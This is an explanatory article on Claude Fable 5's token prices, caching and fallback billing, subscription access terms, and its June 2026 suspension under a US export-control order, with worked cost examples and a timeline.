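# Claude Fable 5: price, free access period and cloud availability

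## What is Claude Fable 5, and how is access to it sold?

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and images and writes text in reply. The American AI company Anthropic built it for long technical work such as programming, document analysis and scientific research. Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A token is a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word.

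Claude Fable 5 is no longer the newest of its line. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September at the same base price, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November at $8 and $40, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, in the developer documentation, now labels the model "legacy", with retirement no earlier than 9 June 2027.

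### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic described the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. These safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each exchange and stop the main model from answering if it touches on certain subjects. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Mythos 5 runs with the cybersecurity checks off. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives its strongest models to people who defend computer networks and maintain critical software.

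Both versions cost the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* also gives them the same technical limits: a context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) of one million tokens, and up to 128,000 tokens of output per request. A Fable 5 customer therefore gets the abilities of Mythos 5 except in a few fields. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a classifier, and that the two versions perform effectively the same in those sessions.

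Anthropic announced the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. It was the first of what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models, a tier above its Opus models. Anthropic judged the preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). Only Glasswing partners got access, including JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model* (Cabili, 2026) gave their price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

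Until June, the best Claude model available to customers outside Glasswing was Claude Opus 4.8, which DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* called Anthropic's previous flagship. Fable 5's prices of $10 and $50 were double those of Opus 4.8, but 60% lower than what Glasswing partners had paid for Mythos Preview.

### Tokens, and why agents use so many

Language models break text into tokens before processing it. Common short words are usually one token, while longer or rarer words take several. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters, though this varies by language. Dartmouth's *AI Tokens General Guide* uses the common rule of thumb that a token is four characters, or three quarters of a word. By that rule, a 1,000-word letter is about 1,300 tokens. Uploaded files and images also use tokens.

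Input tokens are what the model reads: the user's question, any instructions and attachments, and everything earlier in the conversation. Output tokens are what it writes. For Fable 5, Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

Each new message sends the whole conversation through the model again, so the model processes the first question once for every reply. This repetition adds little processing in a short chat but a great deal with an agent, which is a model working in a loop. The agent processes the task, chooses a step, uses a tool (to open a file or run a test, for example), processes the result and chooses the next step. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, likened the growing text to a snowball.

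As an invented but plausible example, suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each round adds 500 tokens written by the model and 1,500 tokens of tool results. After 100 rounds the text has grown to 210,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. But the model rereads all the accumulated text in every round, first 10,000 tokens, then 12,000, then 14,000 and so on, which adds up to 10.9 million input tokens, compared with 50,000 output tokens. Over 200 rounds the input comes to 41.8 million tokens, nearly four times as much for twice the rounds. A chat of five questions and answers, with 200 tokens in each question and 400 in each answer, uses about 9,000 tokens of input and output combined.

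In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as coding agents on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with prompt caching, which stores text the model has already processed so that reusing it costs less.

The study also found that token usage is hard to predict. The most expensive of four runs at the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. The models' own advance estimates were too low and only loosely correlated with their actual usage. The same mechanism applies to Fable 5, but the exact ratios may not, because it was not yet on sale and was not among the eight models studied.

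Anthropic has published much smaller multiples. In its figures for an earlier generation of models, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the comparisons. Bai and colleagues compared agents working through entire code repositories with fairly brief exchanges, whereas Anthropic drew on its own usage data, so any single multiplier is a poor guide to a particular bill.

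This matters especially for Fable 5 because Anthropic markets it for work that uses the most tokens. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that customers could leave the model running on long projects overnight, and advised them to give it their hardest work. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 completed in a day a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

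### Three ways to buy access

Developers can buy access to Fable 5 directly from Anthropic through its API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. Anthropic charges for the tokens in each request and reply. Large organisations on consumption-based Enterprise contracts pay the same per-token rates. The only limits on the cost of a long job are those that customers set themselves, but these customers had full access from the first day. Anthropic rolled the model out to subscribers in stages because it could not predict demand.

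Individuals and smaller teams mostly use Fable 5 through a subscription. Anthropic sells Pro and Max plans to individuals, Team plans to groups and seat-based Enterprise contracts to larger organisations, and has since added an Ultra plan. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, mentioned $100 and $200 a month as the fees involved in the dispute over whether subscribers would keep the model. The fee covers use of Claude, up to a weekly limit, in Anthropic's own products, including the website, the phone app and the programming tool Claude Code.

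Subscribers don't pay per token within their plan, but the tokens they use count towards a weekly allowance. Fable models use up this allowance faster than other Claude models do, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Subscribers who run out, or whose plan does not include Fable 5, can pay for it with usage credits, which are bought in advance for use beyond the plan. The free plan has never offered Fable 5.

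Businesses can also buy access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and resell AI models. At launch, Anthropic listed Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, as well as on Claude Platform on AWS, a version of its own platform for Amazon's cloud customers. This suits companies that already keep their data and run their software with one of the three. Anthropic requires the model's inputs and outputs to be kept for 30 days, however a business gets access.

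### Fallback

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model can answer instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, fallback is automatic in the Claude apps, where the user sees a notice, the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. API customers have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request returns only a refusal.

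At launch, the substitute model was always Opus 4.8. By autumn, Anthropic was sending flagged biology and chemistry requests to the newer Claude Opus 5, but it still sent flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

Customers who pay by the token pay the substitute's rate for its answer, which for Opus 4.8 is half Fable 5's rate. The charge for the refusal itself has changed. In June, under Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal before any output was free. If the classifier stopped an answer partway through, the customer paid for the input and for whatever Fable 5 had already written. By September Anthropic was also charging for refusals before any output in some categories, including biology and the development of competing AI models. It said this would disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and that it rarely flagged harmless requests in those categories.

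Some harmless requests are also caught. Penn told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*) that the company had been deliberately cautious and that some legitimate scientific and security work would be sent to Opus 4.8. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions predates a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic added before the model's return in July. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag ordinary coding and debugging more often. An August update to the biology safeguards had the opposite effect, so the launch figure is not a reliable guide to the rate after these changes.

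### Main events, June to November 2026

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and paying subscribers get Fable 5 at no extra cost.
- 12 June: The US government places export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all users.
- 26 June: The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 30 June: The government lifts the controls on Fable 5.
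- 1 July: Fable 5 returns, and subscribers may spend up to half their weekly limits on it, at first only through 7 July.
- 19 July: Anthropic ends that offer, after letting it run past the original date.
- 20 July: Max and Team Premium plans begin to include Fable 5, while Pro and Team Standard users need credits, under terms Willison quoted.
- 24 July: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5, by the date Willison (2026) gives; it is cheaper to run than Fable 5, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.
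- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and cuts the cost of re-reading processed text by 75%, as Axios reported.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, a fifth below the earlier price, as Franzen reported.

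## What did Fable 5 cost per token, and how is a bill worked out?

Anthropic bills each kind of Fable 5 token at its own rate and adds up the charges. The headline rates are $10 per million tokens for ordinary input and $50 per million for ordinary output. Anthropic set separate rates for cached text, for work that can wait and for processing only in the United States, and these matter more to many customers than the headline rates.

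### The June price list

All figures are in dollars per million tokens on Anthropic's own API.

| | Standard | Batch | US-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $10.00 | $5.00 | $11.00 |
| Output | $50.00 | $25.00 | $55.00 |
| Cache write, kept for 5 minutes | $12.50 | $6.25 | $13.75 |
| Cache write, kept for 1 hour | $20.00 | $10.00 | $22.00 |
| Cache read | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.10 |

The standard rates are those in Anthropic's *Pricing* at launch. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on 31 August, lists the same figures for Fable 5 and also gives the batch and US-only rates for cached text.

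Anthropic halves the price of batch jobs, which are sets of requests whose answers the customer doesn't need immediately. US-only processing, which a customer selects with a setting in the request, adds 10% to every rate. Without that setting, Anthropic may process the request in any region. The two adjustments combine, so the rates for a US-only batch job are $5.50 for input and $27.50 for output.

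Anthropic adds no surcharge for long requests. The rate per token is the same for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000, and the longer request costs $9 for input alone. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens, or 2.5 cents of Fable 5 input, and that a research paper in PDF form can reach 125,000 tokens, or $1.25.

Some tools cost extra. Web searches are $10 per thousand, and the text they return counts as input, both when it arrives and on later turns of the conversation. Fetching a page from a known address has no charge beyond the tokens. Anthropic's Managed Agents service adds $0.08 for each hour an agent runs. The search and hourly fees are the same for every model. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour agent session on Opus 4.8 with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.705. At Fable 5's rates the same session would cost $1.33, slightly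 less than double because the hourly fee stays the same.

The amount of thinking is harder to predict. Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, and customers cannot turn this off. Anthropic offers an effort setting that they can lower to control the depth of thinking and the cost.

These are list prices. Anthropic negotiates discounts with some high-volume customers and gives new API users a small amount of free credit for testing.

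### One request, priced on six options

Suppose a customer sends Fable 5 a request of 100,000 tokens, about 75,000 words, and the model writes 20,000 tokens in reply. The input costs $1.00 (a tenth of a million tokens at $10 per million) and the output also costs $1.00 (a fiftieth of a million at $50 per million), for a total of $2.00. The same request would cost $1.00 as a batch job, or $2.20 with US-only processing.

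The next table shows what the same request would cost at the list rates of other models available around June, assuming identical token counts and no caching.

| Model | Input, per million | Output, per million | 100,000 in, 20,000 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | $10 | $50 | $2.00 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $1.10 |
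| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $15 | $0.60 |

Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview", which cost five times as much as Opus 4.8.

For most buyers, Opus 4.8 is the more useful comparison. Everyone except the Glasswing partners was moving up from Opus 4.8 or a cheaper model, so Fable 5 was a price rise for them. Even the partners did not necessarily pay the Mythos Preview rates of $25 and $125. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company had committed $100 million in usage credits to cover their work, so some of them may have paid little or nothing.

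Fable 5's price looks less unusual next to that of Opus 4.1, an older model that Anthropic was phasing out but still listed at $15 and $75. Fable 5 was a third cheaper per token.

Fast mode is a version of Opus that produces output more quickly for a higher price. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic advertised 2.5 times the normal speed at a third of what fast mode had cost on earlier models. The new rates of $10 and $50 matched Fable 5's, so in June customers could choose between Fable 5, the stronger model, and the faster Opus 4.8 at the same rates. Anthropic did not offer fast mode for Fable 5.

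Each Claude model in the table costs five times as much for output as for input, so Fable 5 costs exactly twice as much as standard Opus 4.8 for any mix of the two. GPT-5.5's output costs six times its input, so its price relative to Fable 5 depends on the mix. Fable 5 costs twice as much for input and 1.67 times as much for output. OpenAI also sells a cheaper "flex" tier for requests that can wait. *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, an unofficial page that also promotes a reseller, lists GPT-5.5's flex rates as $2.50 for input and $15 for output, against $5 and $25 for a Fable 5 batch job.

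The cost of processing a text depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model divides the text into. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, the software that does the dividing, with Opus 4.7, and estimates that the new one can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. As futurestackreviews pointed out in *Auditing a Model You Can See But Can't Price*, Opus 4.8 uses the newer tokenizer too, so the change doesn't widen the price gap between it and Fable 5. Fable 5 therefore cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8 for the same text, not the roughly 2.6 times you would get by combining the doubled price with the tokenizer change.

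Sonnet 4.6 predates the tokenizer change, so Fable 5 costs 3.3 times as much per token but could cost up to 4.5 times as much for the same document. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also approximate, since OpenAI uses its own tokenizer. None of these prices account for how many tokens a model needs to finish a job, which can affect the bill more than the rate does.

### Caching and the bill for an agent

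Without caching, a customer pays the full input rate every time an agent rereads its accumulated text. With caching, the customer pays when Anthropic first stores the text (a write) and each time a later request begins with the same text (a read). A write costs 1.25 times the ordinary input rate for five minutes of storage, or twice that rate for an hour. A read costs a tenth of the ordinary rate. Five-minute storage saves money after one read, because a write and a read together cost 1.35 times as much as processing the text once, while processing it twice without caching costs 2 times as much. One-hour storage saves money after two reads.

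API customers have to turn caching on. The simplest way is to use a single setting, after which Anthropic caches more of the conversation as it grows.

An agent might work for 50 turns, each time reading the same 100,000 tokens of instructions and code and writing 1,000 tokens. Without caching, the 5 million input tokens cost $50.00 and the 50,000 output tokens cost $2.50, for a total of $52.50. With caching, the customer pays $1.25 to write the context to the cache once, $5.00 to read it 50 times and the same $2.50 for output. The total is then $8.75, a saving of 83%.

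The total is $8.75 only if the customer loads the cache with a separate request before the 50 turns begin. If the first turn writes the cache, only 49 turns read from it and the total is $8.65.

The same job on Opus 4.8 would cost $26.25 without caching and about $4.40 with it. Fable 5 with caching would cost a third as much as Opus 4.8 without it, so a customer choosing between the two models for work like this should probably check the caching first.

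Caching can cost more than it saves if requests are too far apart. Each read renews the storage period, so an agent that takes a step every minute can keep a five-minute cache alive all day. But if every step involves a ten-minute test, the cache expires each time and every turn incurs the charge for a new write. The bill then rises to $65.00, which is more than the job would cost without caching. The one-hour option would reduce it to $9.50.

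The largest simplification in this example is the fixed context, since a real agent's context grows. The invented 100-round agent in the introduction, which read 10.9 million tokens and produced 50,000, would cost $111.50 on Fable 5 without caching. With a cache that never lapses, it would cost $15.79: $2.60 to write 208,000 tokens to the cache, $10.69 to read 10.7 million from it, and $2.50 for output.

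Cache reads make up about two thirds of that bill, even at a tenth of the input rate. This is why a later change to the cache-read price mattered so much to people running agents. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million tokens for cache reads on Fable 5.1 and $0.20 on Fable 5.2.

Both agent examples leave out search fees and refused requests. They also assume the earlier text never changes. If the customer edits the instructions at the top, the stored version no longer matches, and the agent has to write it again.

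Batch pricing is little help to a single agent, because it needs each answer before it can take the next step. It suits large sets of independent requests, such as summaries of 10,000 documents. The calculator on *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator* ignores caching when the user selects batch, but Anthropic allows customers to combine the two discounts. If those 10,000 requests share a long set of instructions, reading the instructions from the cache costs $0.50 per million tokens with both discounts.

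### Billing when Opus 4.8 answers instead

Secondary sources differ on what a customer pays when Fable 5's classifiers block a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. According to *Fable 5 Pricing + Cost Calculator*, the customer pays Opus rates for the whole request. According to a reply in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, the customer pays Fable rates for Fable's part and Opus rates for the rest.

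Anthropic's documentation supports the split, since Anthropic bills each attempt separately at the rates of the model that ran it. The calculator's total is right only when Fable 5's attempt is free, which in June meant it was blocked before any output. For the Claude apps, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* likewise describes the Opus response as a separate charge at the Opus model's rates.

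Each model has its own cache, so Opus 4.8 cannot use text cached for Fable 5, and switching models in the middle of a long conversation would normally mean paying to cache it all again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that removes this cost, so the customer pays for the retry as though the conversation had been on Opus 4.8 from the start. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that Anthropic charges the cache-read rate for the text instead of the cache-write rate. The credit covers only text that the customer had already cached for Fable 5.

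The table uses the example of a conversation with 100,000 cached tokens and an answer of 2,000 tokens. It ignores the few tokens in the new question and assumes that Opus writes its answer from the beginning.

| What happens | Fable 5 charge | Opus charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answers normally | $0.20 | none | $0.20 |
| Block before any output, June rules | none | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Block after 500 tokens of output | $0.125 | $0.10 | $0.225 |
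| Biology block before any output, September rules | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Under the June rules, an early block halved the price of the turn, while a late block made it slightly more expensive than an ordinary Fable 5 answer. The last row applies the charge for early refusals that Anthropic had introduced by September. The answer in that row comes from Opus 5, which has the same rates as Opus 4.8. Without the credit, the Opus charge in each case would be about $0.68 instead of $0.10, and nearly all of the $0.68 would be for writing the conversation to a second cache.

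After a late block, Opus 4.8 continues from where Fable 5 stopped if the customer's software displays text as the model writes it. If the software waits for the complete answer, Anthropic discards Fable 5's partial text and Opus 4.8 starts again, so the customer pays for 500 tokens that never appear.

Developers who use Anthropic's built-in retry get the credit automatically. Those who write their own have to send a credit token, a code that comes with the refusal, within five minutes and without changing the original prompt. They also have to request fallback on every call. Bricken and colleagues warned that fallback can't be set for a whole account, and that a feature such as a "retry" button can easily leave out the request.

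After one fallback, the built-in retry normally sends later turns in the conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. Those turns cost half as much as they would on Fable 5. API customers can see which model answered by checking the usage record in each response, which lists every attempt and its tokens. According to the forum reply, Cursor still labelled such requests as Fable 5 in the editor and showed the switch only in the usage or billing breakdown.

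## What were subscribers promised through 22 June?

On 9 June Anthropic promised paying subscribers two weeks of Fable 5 on their existing plans. It would then remove the model from those plans, and subscribers who wanted to keep using it would pay by the token with usage credits. Anthropic hoped to bring Fable 5 back into subscriptions later but gave no date. It suspended the model under a US government order on 12 June, the fourth day, so the plan never ran as announced.

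### The three stages

In the launch post, Anthropic said it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". It wanted subscribers to have the model soon, so it gave them immediate access on temporary terms.

Anthropic said it would include Fable 5 in Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans at no extra cost from launch day through 22 June. It would remove the model from all four plans on 23 June unless it had the capacity to extend that period. Once it had "sufficient capacity", it aimed to make Fable 5 a standard part of subscriptions again as quickly as it could. It promised to tell users about any changes in advance.

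| | 9 to 22 June | From 23 June | Once capacity allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | No access | No access | Nothing announced |
| Pro, Max, Team, seat-based Enterprise | Included, within plan limits | Usage credits only | Included again, no date given |
| API, consumption-based Enterprise | Full access, paid by the token | No change | No change |

Nothing changed on 23 June for customers who pay by the token, because they had paid for every token from the first day. Subscribers' existing fees covered their first two weeks.

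In June, Pro subscribers got the same two weeks of access as Max subscribers, with a smaller allowance for using the model. Anthropic did not distinguish between cheaper and more expensive paid plans until the July terms.

Anthropic did not offer Fable 5 to paying organisations with zero-data-retention agreements, according to MCP Directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* (2026), a guide for programmers published two days after launch. Those agreements forbid Anthropic to store a customer's traffic, which conflicts with the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5.

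### What "no extra cost" covered

Fable 5 was not the default on any plan, so subscribers had to choose it themselves. In Claude Code, choosing it during a session also made it the default for new sessions, so a programmer who tried it once could keep using it without meaning to.

Use of Fable 5 counted against the plan's ordinary limits, which on most paid plans are a session limit that resets every five hours and a weekly limit. Anthropic did not announce a separate cap for the model in the launch post, so subscribers could apparently use their whole allowance on it.

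Fable 5 used up that allowance faster than other models did, and roughly twice as fast as Opus 4.8, according to MCP Directory. Anthropic's help page gives no multiple. The factor of two seems to come from Fable 5's token price, which is twice that of Opus 4.8, and it would be exact if Anthropic measures plan usage by list price. A weekly allowance that covered five days of work on Opus 4.8 would then cover two and a half days on Fable 5 at the same daily token use.

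An unrelated promotion partly offset this for some users. The *Claude Cowork June 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the usual five-hour limit in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, from 5 June to 5 July for subscribers on the same four kinds of plan. If Fable 5 did count double, a Cowork user could do about as much with it in one session as with Opus 4.8 before the promotion. The weekly limit did not change, so the week's allowance would still run out in half the time. The promotion did not apply to chat or Claude Code.

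### Usage credits

According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, subscribers using credits pay standard API rates, the same as developers using the API.

A subscriber turns credits on in the account settings, adds a payment method and buys a balance. People who subscribed through a phone app have to do this on the website. Subscribers can set a monthly spending limit or choose no limit. They can also turn on auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below an amount they pick. Anthropic charges for credits on top of the subscription fee.

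Subscribers normally use credits only after their plan's allowance runs out. If they have credits enabled when they reach a limit, Claude displays "Now using credits" and keeps working, and Anthropic charges further requests to their balance. Claude stops only if the balance runs out (with auto-reload off) or spending reaches the monthly limit. Subscribers without credits have to wait for the limit to reset. For Fable 5, Anthropic planned to require credits from the first token starting on 23 June, even if the subscriber had allowance left.

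Subscribers could still spend money on Fable 5 during the free access period, because "no extra cost" applied only up to their plan's limits. Anyone with credits enabled could exceed those limits without noticing.

By early July Anthropic was also selling credits at a discount. Its *Buy usage bundles* listed $50 of credit for $45, $250 for $200 and $1,000 for $700. Pro and Max subscribers could buy up to $2,000 worth a month, and Team plans up to $3,000 worth. The largest discount brought Fable 5 down to $7 and $35 per million tokens, below the API list price, but few people with a $100 plan would have wanted to spend $700 at once.

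### Willison's $110 day

In the best-documented case from launch day, Simon Willison spent about five and a half hours with the model on a $100-a-month Max plan (*Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison, 2026). He used $110.42 worth of tokens, all covered by his subscription.

One session accounted for $99.26 of that. Willison had asked Fable 5 to change Datasette Agent, one of his programs, so that it could pause mid-task and ask the user for approval. Fable 5 built the feature, then reworked a second program that it depended on. Willison thought the result looked like several days' work.

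The $110.42 is an estimate of what the tokens would have cost on the API. It comes from AgentsView, a tool that reads the logs of coding agents on the user's computer. Willison had to enter Fable 5's prices by hand because the model was so new. He also used Fable 5 on the Claude website that day for a different project, and the tool probably didn't count that use.

Willison paid nothing beyond his monthly fee, but some later accounts got this wrong. Park (2026), in *Fable 5 Goes Paid*, described a "$110.42 bill", and MCP Directory wrote that Willison had used up that amount of API credit.

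He published a breakdown by type of token earlier the same day, when the running total was $82.92, in *Setting a custom price for a model in AgentsView* (Willison, 2026). The table compares it with the first day's use in sheets.works' *A live Data Drop*, a web page built with Fable 5 that reports figures from its makers' own logs. The dollar figures for Willison are his token counts multiplied by the launch rates, and their sum is within a cent of his total.

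| | Willison, tokens | At list price | sheets.works, tokens | At list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 57.6 million | $57.60 | 124.3 million | $124.34 |
| Cache writes | 769,300 | $9.62 | 3.05 million | $38.12 |
| Other input | 64,400 | $0.64 | 77,885 | $0.78 |
| Output | 300,900 | $15.05 | 938,211 | $46.91 |
| Total | | $82.91 | | $210.15 |

Rereading stored text made up most of the cost in both cases, 69% for Willison and 59% for sheets.works. Without caching, Willison's tokens up to that point would have cost about $600. The sheets.works team also paid nothing extra because its plan included the model.

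A full day of use like Willison's would have cost more in credits than a month of his plan. Twenty such days would cost about $2,208 at the standard rate, or about $1,608 if he bought as many of the largest bundles as Anthropic allowed.

List prices can't tell us whether Anthropic lost money on him, because Anthropic does not publish what it spends to serve a token. Commenters in the launch-day thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, argued over whether subscriptions run at a loss, but none of them had Anthropic's figures.

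### How quickly the limits ran out

Willison did not report hitting a limit, but other subscribers hit theirs within minutes. One Hacker News commenter used up a five-hour allowance in under 8 minutes, then spent about $15 before managing to stop the model. Another, on the $200 Max plan, used 15% of the five-hour limit in 22 minutes by having Fable 5 reorganise a complex piece of code. At that pace, the allowance would have lasted nearly two and a half hours.

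MCP Directory quoted a worse case from Reddit. A subscriber on the $100 Max plan left two sessions running, and in about half an hour they used up the five-hour limit and $100 in credits. That is at least $200 an hour at list price, without counting the allowance. Willison, on the same plan, averaged about $20 an hour.

Settings explain much of the difference. The Reddit user ran both sessions at max effort with ultracode, the heaviest setting in Claude Code. More effort means more thinking, which Anthropic counts as output. Willison gave Fable 5 the same small drawing task at each of five effort levels, and it produced 1,929 tokens at the lowest and 14,430 at the highest. Ultracode could also use up an allowance without Fable 5. A Hacker News commenter on the $100 plan had done so in about 20 minutes with Opus 4.8.

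These anonymous accounts come from people annoyed or surprised enough to post, so they are weak evidence about the typical subscriber. They do show a wide range, with a tenfold difference between ways of using the same model, compared with a twofold difference between models.

Programmers soon began to ration Fable 5. Some had it investigate a project and write a detailed plan, which they gave to Opus 4.8 to carry out. One Reddit user had Fable 5 direct copies of the cheaper Sonnet, which did the work, and reported a much lower token bill with no visible loss of quality. MCP Directory advised readers to have Fable 5 save its plans and test scripts as files, which would still be useful after 22 June. But the top comment in one Reddit thread it cited argued that people on paid plans couldn't use the model enough to see its benefits.

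### Capacity or sales tactic?

Anthropic attributed the staged access to capacity. Subscribers pay a flat fee and can run extra jobs within their limits at no added charge, so a popular new model can attract more work than the company has chips to run. API customers have a reason to hold back because they pay for each job. Two weeks of included access would let Anthropic measure subscriber demand, and the removal date would protect it if demand was too high. Willison (2026) understood the plan this way, writing in July that Anthropic had wanted a better idea of demand and available compute before committing to cheap access for subscribers.

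Many subscribers suspected a sales tactic. A commenter on Hacker News quoted the three stages, called the "offer, then remove" part "a bit eyebrow-raising", and guessed that Anthropic wanted to move subscribers to usage-based billing. The commenter also doubted that the model would ever return to the plans. MCP Directory wrote that "the free window is the trial, not the product". The press encouraged this view. IBTimes UK's *Claude Fable 5 Is Free Until 22 June* (2026) listed seven things to try before Anthropic started charging.

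The terms gave the sceptics some grounds for doubt. Anthropic set a date for removing Fable 5 from the plans but none for returning it, and only Anthropic could judge when capacity was sufficient. A shortage alone did not require removing the model entirely, because Anthropic could have kept it in the plans with a lower cap, as it did in July. Anthropic also expected to have enough capacity on 23 June for subscribers who bought credits.

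That last point is weaker than it looks, because charging by the token is a common way to ration something scarce, and it moves people into metered use whether or not the seller wants that. Anthropic also announced the end date on the first day and said it aimed to restore the model, which gave subscribers a reason to wait instead of buying credits. A company that mainly wanted to sell credits would probably not have mentioned restoring it. Limited capacity therefore seems the better explanation for the staging, although Anthropic may well have welcomed the extra revenue.

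Removing the model also put subscriptions at risk. When Anthropic changed course in July, Willison asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model.

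## What happened to the free access period in practice?

The free access period Anthropic planned for 9 to 22 June lasted less than four days. On 12 June the company switched Fable 5 off for everyone to comply with a US government order, and the model stayed offline until 1 July. Anthropic then offered subscribers a week of limited access and extended that offer twice. On 20 July it made Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive plans and began charging subscribers on cheaper plans by the token for using it.

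### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Export controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad, but this directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department.

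Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed their own nationality checks.

The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic objected that the finding was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that it did not justify recalling a commercial product.

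The shutdown took several hours. Willison (2026) described a script that sent Fable 5 a one-word message through the API about once a minute. The last reply came just before 6:58 pm Pacific time. At 6:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after Anthropic received the order, the script got an error message recommending Opus 4.8. The script tested only one API account, and subscribers using the apps may have lost access at a slightly different time.

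Subscribers therefore had three to four of the promised fourteen days, depending on the hour of the launch. They lost ten full days, from 13 to 22 June, including every weekend in the free period.

### Refunds

Anthropic reportedly offered refunds for the unused part of their subscriptions to people who had bought a more expensive plan specifically to use Fable 5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026), citing Forbes, said the offer covered Pro, Max and Team subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June. Happy Mag's *A Four-Day Fable* gave nearly the same terms. Anthropic did not mention refunds in its 12 June statement or in its later notice about the model's return, so these details come from secondary reports.

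The refund process seems to have gone badly for some customers. According to Tech Times' *US Government Pulls Anthropic's Fable 5 Offline*, subscribers had to cancel in a desktop browser, and those who had paid through Apple's App Store had to apply to Apple. Some who had upgraded to Max said Anthropic offered them only part of the price difference and no way to return to their old plan. Others said Anthropic turned them down because they had cancelled too quickly. Tech Times gave no names or numbers, so it is hard to tell how common these problems were.

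On the reported deadline of 20 June, it was still unclear whether the model would return, which it did eleven days later. A subscriber who cancelled to get the refund would have had to sign up again to benefit from the July offer.

None of these reports describes compensation for people who had subscribed before 9 June. Their plans did not include Fable 5 when they bought them, so they lost an extra they had not expected. The July offer partly made up for the loss, although Anthropic did not present it as compensation.

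### What happened on 23 June

The switch to usage credits planned for 23 June had no practical effect because the model was offline that day.

Anthropic dated the suspension from 12 June and restored access on 1 July, but some secondary pages give a different account. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells AI training and advice, wrongly told readers on 23 June that Fable 5 had left their subscriptions that morning and was now available only through credits. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the suspension had ended around 18 June. The article may have been based on the schedule Anthropic published at launch.

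Anthropic never put all subscribers on credits. It set three more dates for doing so in July and moved the first two. When the third date arrived, it switched only the cheaper plans and seats to credits.

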